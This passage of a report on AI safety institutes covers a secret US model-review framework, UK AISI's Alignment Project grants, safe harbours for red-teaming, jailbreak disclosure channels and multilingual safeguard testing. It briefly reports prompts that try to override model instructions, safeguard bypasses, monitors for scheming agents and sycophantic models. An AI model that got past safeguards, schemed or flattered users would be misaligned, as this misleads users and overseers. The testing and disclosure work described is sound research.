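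The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, as the order required. They were supposed to design it with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a government briefing a few days later. The government has kept the framework secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive".

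Some of the framework's content leaked to Axios. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays Axios's report that the framework exempts open models, and that the government reviews closed ones in secure environments and limits their use by the developer's own staff for 30 days. If that is accurate, a review would hold back research at a company that relies on its newest model for it. The exemption is also odd as a security measure, since a developer cannot withdraw an open model after releasing it.

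Critics from different political camps doubt that the system is voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto approval regime, citing the loss of public access to Anthropic's Fable model and the restrictions on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion.

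Although the order's text supports the government's description, the events of June support the critics'. The government was able to stop Anthropic without the order because it already had export controls. A developer that refuses a voluntary review therefore has to consider what else the government might do. This gives American testers leverage that UK AISI lacks, but it also makes access depend on what the officials in charge want.

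De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models before release and to keep its test questions secret, but she objects to secret rules. She points out that export controls have long combined classified methods with published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. Officials could likewise publish the level of computing power or ability at which an AI model needs a review. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to check but could miss a small model with unusual hacking skills, so the government would have to keep revising it.

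### When Washington objects to British testing

The American government can also affect what other countries get to test. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and that the American government wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them.

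The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. But two days later the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

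UK AISI therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's tolerance, which its agreements with the companies cannot secure. An American review that used the full 30 days could also take up most of the time before a launch, even if UK AISI were allowed to test afterwards. The US and UK institutes could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

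### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

In spring 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing or copying it. NIST lists the agreement as a CRADA, the type of contract that members of its consortium sign. OpenMined's software could help with the lack of trust between testers and developers.

Developers and institutes each have information they want to keep from the other. A developer does not want to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone who copied them could run it. An institute does not want to send secret questions about weapons to a company's servers, where staff might read them or use them to train the next model. UK AISI has asked developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, but it has to trust them to keep that promise.

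One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. A test might work like this:

1. The institute and the developer agree on a program that will run the test and on which results it may release.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the institute sends its encrypted questions.
3. The chip provides evidence that it is running the agreed program. Each side checks this before releasing the key to its own material.
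4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results, such as a score for each subject.

The institute can test the model without holding it or showing the developer its questions. This could make developers more willing to grant early access, and might let institutes in smaller countries test models that companies would not otherwise trust them with. The chip could also record a digital fingerprint of the model, which the institute could later compare with the released version's if the developer allowed it.

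Enclaves suit fixed sets of questions better than the testing done in 2025, when testers spent months reading the model's answers, changing their attacks and trying again, with frequent advice from the company's engineers. Testers could not work this way if an enclave showed them only a final score, but releasing every answer would protect much less. Enclaves also have security flaws, so both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The developer would still have to agree to the test.

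## How do public grants and hiring build a research community?

Institutes need more researchers than they can employ, so UK AISI also pays people outside government. It opened four funding schemes between October 2024 and July 2025. The largest, the Alignment Project, has £27 million for 60 research projects, and its backers include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. In the United States, NIST cannot fund researchers through its consortium, because the contracts members sign do not let NIST pay them.

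### From small grants to a large fund

Before it ran any open competition, UK AISI commissioned studies one at a time. For example, it funded Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about how far AI might automate their work, and posted the results in late summer 2024.

The first competition, the Systemic Safety Grants, opened that October. UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes their subject as the wider risks to society from using AI, beyond the capabilities of any one model. A model might pass every test a bank gives it, but if most banks relied on that model, a single fault could disrupt them all at once. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also presented the grants as a way to build public trust so that the country would adopt AI faster.

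UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency, helped run the competition, according to UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024). In April 2025, UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so the round cost £4 million at most. The FAQ also mentions a second phase, but the institute has not announced any awards from one on its blog.

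The bounty of November 2024 had the narrower purpose of helping UK AISI test for dangerous capabilities. It sought new evaluations and new agent scaffolds, which are the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. The bounty was meant more to equip the institute than to support a research field. None of the institute's later blog posts announces winners.

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits in any country. It covered four security problems, including the misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems. According to UK AISI, applicants could wait 12 weeks for a first answer, spend four to six weeks on a full proposal and wait another 12 weeks for a decision. The process could therefore take up to seven months. The institute would normally pay only after approving a final report. A university can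 usually cover a researcher's salary until then, but a small non-profit may not be able to.

### How the Alignment Project chose its researchers

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, for grants that would typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The two challenges set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* are to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try to.

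UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* together show how the selection worked:

1. Applicants had six weeks to send in a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. More than 800 outlines arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. Reviewers scored each outline on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver it. They shortlisted 101.
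3. Each shortlisted team got a "research sponsor" from the institute, who was to spend four weeks helping to improve the plan and the budget.
4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The guidance required the final panel to be independent of the sponsors, who might otherwise have favoured projects they had helped to write.
5. UK AISI announced 60 awards on 19 February 2026, about three months later than planned.

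About one applicant in thirteen succeeded. The first round of review was by far the most selective, and the original timetable allowed one week for it. If the institute kept to that timetable, its reviewers had to assess more than 100 outlines a day. The average award was about £450,000 if the whole fund went to these projects. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

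Besides money, grant recipients can get cloud computing, which many university groups need because they cannot afford to train or run large models. They can also consult an alignment researcher from the institute throughout the project. Private funders may invest in work with commercial potential.

Many of the projects come from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach, whereas theirs is designed to follow a known probability distribution.

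Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more funded projects. Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. A team led by the statistician John Duchi is asking what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

Attracting people like these is probably the project's best contribution to the field, since many could easily have worked on something else. Keeping them is harder. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects the institute funds directly, and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Applicants pointed out that they were supposed to start within about two weeks, which left no time to recruit anyone. A six-month grant on those terms will mostly pay people who already have jobs.

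### One project, from call to paper

Results are only starting to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a September 2026 paper, credits grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

The Alignment Project has run only one round, so the researchers presumably went through the 2025 selection. That round required an outline by 10 September, a month with a sponsor and a full proposal in mid-October, and the awards were announced in February. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, recipients then sign a funding agreement, report on their progress and normally receive their money monthly in arrears. The paper came out about 14 months after the call opened and seven months after the announcement.

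Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training, on huge amounts of text, and the later training that shapes how it answers users. In alignment midtraining, developers use this stage to teach good behaviour, hoping it will carry over to situations the later training does not cover. The paper's references include work on the subject published by OpenAI in March 2026 and by Anthropic in May. Both came out after the awards, so outsiders were using public money to test the idea while developers were still working on it. This is a good use of a grant because a company has less reason to look for weaknesses in its own method.

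The researchers also used AI, under supervision, to help generate ideas and run experiments. If this works well, a small team could do more with a short grant, though someone still has to check the output.

One paper with two funders cannot show what the public grant achieved, because the work might have gone ahead with only Coefficient Giving's money, perhaps more slowly. Each recipient has to send UK AISI a final report, which staff compare with the agreed outcomes. Those reports would be much better evidence, but the guidance does not mention publishing them.

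### What companies paid for, and whether they steer the research

Four large technology companies back the Alignment Project:

- OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is a fifth of the fund, enough for about 12 average grants. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer it.
- Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.
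- Anthropic joined at the launch. The government did not publish an amount, but Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the company would provide computing resources.
- Microsoft joined in February 2026, also without a published amount.

The other backers are public bodies, charities and investors, including Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It is unclear whether the £27 million includes Amazon's credits. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) listed the credits on top of the original £15 million.

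City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued at the launch that relying so heavily on corporate partners raised questions about independence. Developers might use their money to favour research that helps them sell products, or to keep awkward questions off the research agenda.

The independent panel only partly answers this. It guards against favouritism by the institute's own sponsors, but under the same guidance each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than the institute can set their own grant terms. Suppose the panel finds 80 proposals worth funding, public money covers 50, and a company pays for ten of the rest. All 60 funded proposals have passed expert review, but the company has picked a sixth of them.

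OpenAI says its grant did not influence which projects were selected and only increased the number of approved projects the fund could pay for. The dates support most of this, because full proposals were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, too late to have had much chance to shape the call. The grant could still have affected which approved projects got money. Anthropic and Amazon were involved from the start, although UK AISI presents the research priorities as its own.

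UK AISI probably has more influence over the research than any company. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, its post introducing the research agenda, says it covers some topics in more detail because the institute's own teams and collaborators have worked on them. Many of the alignment questions concern debate and other ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, specialises in debate. The post invites ideas from outside the agenda and points applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit. Developers can therefore influence the field without funding it, because they have already published many of the questions.

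The scoring also favours work that developers can use. Under the "actionable" criterion, applicants had to consider how their research fitted "industry or regulatory needs". This is sensible for a fund that wants companies to adopt its results, but a researcher who suspects that a popular safety method does not work, and has no replacement, may find it harder to score well.

The published awards do not appear to favour the projects developers would prefer. Bergemann and Morris want to give tools to policymakers as well as companies. LawZero, a non-profit, is developing an AI system trained to have as little agency as possible, while the leading companies are competing to build more capable agents. However, the list of awards leaves out the proposals that funders rejected. To check whether developers influenced the choices, an outsider would need the panel's scores and the name of each project's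 funder.

LawZero's award also shows how small the field is. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. So do Zico Kolter, who is on OpenAI's board, and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, but there is no sign that Bengio helped choose his own organisation. The institute could remove any doubt by publishing which advisers recused themselves from which decisions.

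### Other sources of money

Canada's AI Safety Institute gives its research programme more distance from government by funding it through CIFAR, a research charity that is supported by governments and private donors and runs the programme independently. CIFAR also contributed up to C$1 million to the Alignment Project on the institute's behalf, reserved for Canadian research. Reserving the money protects a small country's researchers in a worldwide competition, but the government's priorities can then affect who gets funded. In March 2026 CIFAR announced over C$1 million more for research on the social side of AI safety.

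Much of the field had previously relied on philanthropy. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety and Transformer's own main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million (roughly $36 million) is three times as much, although it is a single round and not a yearly budget. ARIA, which funds high-risk research for the British government, has a larger programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI project.

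Developers also fund research without going through a government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced more than $5 million for 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo Research, was funded to work on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. A single public round of £27 million is large next to such sums, so available funding changes a lot when a round is held one year and not the next.

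In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had prepared to apply, including many of the roughly 740 unsuccessful first-round applicants, have to find other funding or return to their previous subjects. A smaller round every year might do more for the field than a large one at unpredictable intervals, because a university can't offer someone a three-year post on the chance of another call.

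### Hiring into government

UK AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024. Its early senior recruits came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, saying it wanted to hire people there and work more closely with the American institute.

Pay is an obvious obstacle, but civil service rules also cause problems. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, describes several in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. Name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels are meant to make hiring fair, but they can make it harder to recognise someone with a rare technical skill. For example, a panel that cannot see an applicant's name may not know that she wrote the best-known paper on the subject.

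Security clearance takes a long time and is difficult to get without many years of residence in Britain. A specialist without clearance could design a public test of a model's knowledge of chemistry, but could not join a classified discussion about which answers would help someone build a weapon. This is a serious restriction in a field whose experts come from all over the world.

The institute has found ways around some of the rules. It piloted "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring but keep the usual standards for interviews and oversight. Wallich thinks the institute's sense of mission also attracts people who could earn more elsewhere. He warns that the benefits will spread only if the rest of the public sector adopts similar methods.

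Governments can also bring in staff temporarily. The agreement that the British and American institutes signed in April 2024 provided for exchanges of expert staff. Michael Kratsios's proposed "tours of duty" would similarly bring in specialists from outside government. People accept a short posting more readily than a permanent pay cut, but the institute loses their experience just as it becomes most useful.

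Staff move in both directions between institutes and developers. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows what to ask its developer and which answers to doubt. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. Moves like hers can help a company better understand what government testers need, but they also give officials a reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer.

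Wallich left UK AISI for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, where he manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, a programme for new AI safety researchers. While at UK AISI, he and a colleague developed a course on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. Some of them may have to decide how to respond to evaluation results, though few will run evaluations themselves.

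## What say do civil society and independent researchers have?

Civil society groups and independent researchers can comment on institutes' drafts, attend some of their meetings and contribute work, but they seldom help make decisions. Civil society here means charities, campaign groups, unions and similar bodies outside government and business. Independent researchers are people who test a model without an agreement with its developer. They lack the access that institutes negotiate, so the developer's ordinary terms of service limit what they can safely test.

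### Four degrees of involvement

Asking people for an opinion gives them much less influence than letting them help to decide. The arrangements that institutes and related bodies use fall into four degrees:

- Informing means that an institute tells people what it has done. UK AISI's blog and its published incident reports do this. Readers can object, but only after the decision.
- Consulting means that an institute asks for views and then decides alone. NIST's comment periods and the workshops behind AI 800-4 belong here.
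- Contributing means that outsiders produce part of the work. Volunteers converted tests for Inspect Evals, and members of NIST's consortium can help to write templates and preliminary standards.
- Sharing decisions means that outsiders help to choose what the institute does or which result it accepts. This is rare. The non-profit Arcadia Impact has some say in which tests Inspect Evals lists, though it has depended on UK AISI's money.

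A consortium member may only receive the list of activities, or it may contribute by drafting a template. Members do not choose the task groups, and they need NIST's clearance to discuss the work in public. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation shares decision-making with its premier members, but none of the first seven came from civil society.

It is harder to judge how much say an invitation gives outsiders. In September 2024 the AI Security Institute asked companies and researchers to submit work to a conference on developers' safety frameworks, but it chose who could attend. Governments are the members of the Network, the international group through which institutes compare methods, so civil society groups can attend its meetings only as guests.

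Attending official meetings doesn't guarantee influence either. Civil society groups attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 and afterwards urged governments to prioritize regulating well-established harms, but Britain and the United States set up institutes without regulatory powers.

### The case against relying on model tests

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, published a detailed criticism of UK AISI six months after the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society. It gave three reasons why tests of a model cannot show that people are safe:

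1. Developers can game the tests, by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to run. Existing methods are also particularly bad at measuring effects on minority communities.
2. Small changes to a product can alter the model's behaviour or override its safety features. An institute might test one version while millions of people use another.
3. Safety depends on where and how people use a system. Drug testers know roughly who will take the drug and why, but a general-purpose model has no such fixed use.

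*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the third problem. One company might use a model to draft emails while another uses the same model to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent evaluation. A test of the model's chemistry knowledge would give the same result for both companies and would not show whether the second unfairly rejects good candidates.

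The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted UK AISI to work with sector regulators on testing products in use. It also wanted new laws that would let UK AISI demand access to models and training data, and let it and the regulators block unsafe releases. Developers would also have to disclose energy use, water use and labour practices. Established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, about one and a half times UK AISI's current budget, so the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that industry might have to pay fees or levies.

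Part of this criticism is out of date. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that testers could usually only send prompts to a model, but by 2025 UK AISI had much deeper access. Better access does not solve the third problem, though. UK AISI accepts that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so the two bodies disagree less about what tests can prove than about what government should do besides testing.

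The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to keep using safety tests. When it published a longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), its associate director Andrew Strait said that current methods could provide useful insights but lacked robust standards, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The institute has since turned to the public sector. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports the institute's warning that many approaches still rely on organisations assessing themselves and choosing what to disclose.

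### Did "security" push out bias, work and rights?

When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, called this a move away from reliable and ethical AI towards security threats and crime. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had argued that governments needed their own "sociotechnical expertise", or knowledge of how technology and society affect each other. In the United States, NIST dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in its consortium a month after the British institute was renamed.

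The critics argue that a secure model can still harm people. A hiring system protected against hackers may discriminate against disabled applicants, and a company can use a secure chatbot to monitor its staff. If institutes decide which risks governments measure, the risks they leave out may get less money and attention.

The British government's reason was that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks and give policymakers a scientific basis for dealing with them. There is also a practical case for a narrow remit, since a small body that tried to cover every harm would probably cover most of them badly. Only governments can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons, while universities and charities can study bias in publicly available products, and Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection.

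The change of name also altered less than the argument suggests. UK AISI's first published tests, nine months earlier, had already concentrated on dangerous abilities and safeguards. Research on how AI affects ordinary people continued after the renaming. The AI Security Institute has since announced:

- a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters who ask them about politics, in September 2025;
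- large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive, which *Science* published that December;
- a pilot study, with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks, in February 2026;
- an analysis of 177,000 tools built for AI agents, to find out what people use agents for;
- research showing that the way a user phrases a message affects how readily a model tells the user what they want to hear;
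- RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that checks whether an AI system admits to being one when a user asks.

Several of these studies address part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism, because they measure how AI affects its users as well as what a model can do. Persuasion and deception are also security problems, which may help to explain why this work survived. Work on bias and rights has fared worse, and since the renaming UK AISI has not announced on its blog any study devoted to discrimination or workers' rights. The productivity pilot could help a minister judge AI's economic value, but productivity figures do not show whether workers are paid fairly or watched too closely.

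### Testing without permission

Leaving bias and similar harms to outside researchers works only if those researchers can test the products. OpenAI suspended its automatic bans for UK AISI's testers, but an independent researcher who tried the same attacks could be banned.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this research. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system copied existing work. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

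This affects which models get tested. Researchers worked mostly on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account, and on OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. A stricter company may therefore face less published criticism even if its models are no safer. Some developers had access programmes for researchers, but applicants often heard nothing if they were rejected, and many believed it helped to know someone at the company.

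Nobody knows how much research these rules have prevented. Longpre et al. relied on their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues who had chosen to do safety research, so their evidence leaves out people who gave up or never started.

As a remedy, they proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Without that promise, it might be able to sue them under American laws that ban unauthorised computer access or getting round technical protections. Researchers have to avoid other people's private data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Anthropic and Meta reserved for themselves in 2024.

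A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. A university or other trusted body could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. A technical safe harbour is harder to uphold than a legal one because an attacker can claim to be a researcher, and the company has to decide while the account is still active, whereas a court hearing a legal claim can examine what the person did.

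Neither promise protects researchers from criminal law. If a test might make an image generator produce illegal pictures, for example, only the government can make that test lawful.

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI quickly extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Longpre and colleagues also suggested that NIST's consortium could promote safe harbours among companies, but none of the six task groups that NIST announced in 2026 has that job.

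### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a problem has to tell someone who can fix it. Software companies have an established practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a fault privately, the company gets time to repair it, and the finder can then publish. AI companies have adopted this unevenly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

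In 2025, Longpre and others proposed extending coordinated disclosure from security bugs to AI flaws in general, with standard reports that could reach every affected company. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues turned the idea into a free reporting tool. They first compared 12 existing systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

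Suppose someone finds a security flaw that affects models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and also wants to alert CERT/CC, the American centre that coordinates repairs when a software fault affects several companies. On the figures in that comparison, the four forms require about 30 answers between them. FLARE-AI requires six and works like this:

1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Merely possessing such material can be illegal, so the tool sends those reporters to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.
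2. The tool asks only the questions that fit the case. A reporter who wants to give more detail can fill in up to about 30 fields.
3. It produces a report in a standard format that other software can read.
4. The reporter downloads the report or has the tool send it to chosen developers, databases and public agencies.

By default, the tool does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a list of unrepaired flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

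Developers still treat attacks on safeguards differently from ordinary bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting these attacks. Both companies run bounty programmes that pay for reports on weapons-related answers. Participants need the company's approval to join and must sign a confidentiality agreement that can last indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude attacks on safeguards from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a serious weakness and received only an automated reply.

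Anthropic has opened a better channel for reporting attacks that make its Fable 5 model help with hacking. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, warn other companies, and publish the findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this channel is better because of political pressure, as Anthropic opened it after the US government had cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged weakness of this kind. They want an independent clearing house to receive reports, judge how serious they are and coordinate fixes. Gleave has an interest in how the reporting system develops because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Under the present system, he could reach the right teams through people he knew, which most researchers cannot do.

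### What the British agencies recommend

In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published advice to support outside reporting of weaknesses in AI safeguards. The advice covers bounty programmes and disclosure programmes, according to Professional Security. UK AISI drew on its own tests of safeguards and its experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

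Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. A developer should first look for weaknesses itself and deal with those it finds. It should then define what counts as a successful report and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number. It also needs sound basic security and enough staff to sort through the reports. The two agencies warned that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

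Normal software practice does not fully apply to AI models. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code and then confirm the fix, but a model may give a harmful answer on one attempt and refuse on the next, and blocking one wording may leave others that work. The agencies left open how to judge a weakness's severity without knowing where people will use the model, how companies should handle attacks that work on several models, and how public a programme should be. The last question matters most to independent researchers because it determines what they can publish.

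People with no connection to UK AISI can use its Inspect software to make such reports easier to check, because a developer can rerun the tests. At the DEF CON 32 hacking conference in 2024, participants used it to show that a model did not behave as its documentation claimed. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* explains that each report covered one problem and included a set of test cases, because one bad answer proves little about a system whose answers vary. The organisers paid for well-supported reports.

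### Who is missing, and what taking part costs

Even Longpre and colleagues, who are redesigning the system, heard mostly from well-connected organisations in rich countries. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about FLARE-AI and acknowledge that most of the organisations were North American or European. All 14 academic researchers came from American universities. Neither UK AISI nor the American center is on the list, so the institutes also missed an opportunity to contribute.

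Geography affects what testers find. Outside researchers have discovered weaknesses in languages that have little written material online, which a team working only in English could easily miss. RealityTest covers five languages, which is better than one but still a small share of the languages people use with chatbots. The Alignment Project's funding also went to far fewer countries than its applications came from.

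The people an AI system judges are often missing from consultations too. A rejected tenant or job applicant may not know software was involved, and is unlikely to read a NIST consultation. Organisations such as the National Fair Housing Alliance can speak for some of them, but they have to pay for the staff time themselves.

Anthropic's open channel for hacking-related attacks lets independent researchers publish but pays nothing, while the bounty programmes for weapons-related attacks offer money but require them to keep their findings confidential. A professor with a salary can afford to do the unpaid work, but a freelance researcher, especially one in a country where a few hundred dollars is a month's income, may have to choose a bounty programme or do other work.

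## How do institutes in different countries agree on methods?

Institutes in nine countries and the EU compare their methods through the Network. It has run three joint testing exercises since 2024 and completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. Members agree most about tests that software can run and mark. Tests of agents have been harder to standardise, partly because a fault in the test can look like a failure of the model.

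### Members and names

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the date on its *Mission Statement* (2024). Germany and Italy were potential members at first, but neither has its own seat. A week after the launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper the new cooperation.

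In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither reason explains why the Network dropped the word "safety". The British and American institutes had both dropped it from their names earlier that year, which probably influenced the decision.

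Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. The Americans stayed involved, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 NIST said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement in the Network's discussions.

### The first two exercises

In the first exercise, a trial run before the launch, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks and met weekly to compare results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that scores differed even on primary-school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the British got 94.8% and the Americans 96.4%.

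The Singaporean and American teams had even given the model the same worked examples. After exchanging code and logs, the three teams found two causes. Their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's reply, and the teams differed in how much reasoning they let the model write. Once those settings matched, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team spent longer improving its prompt and told the model to reason step by step. It scored 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. No team had made a mistake this time. The American score better reflects what the model can do with help, and the other two better reflect what it does with basic instructions.

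The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published a first account in February 2025, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

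People fluent in each language then marked the answers. On average they accepted about 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but privacy protections were weaker in English. A third AI model marked the same answers and disagreed with the human markers on 19% of the Japanese ones and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

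An accurately translated prompt could still be a poor test. One intellectual property prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which marked the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so helping someone copy it broke no rule.

### The 2025 exercise on agents

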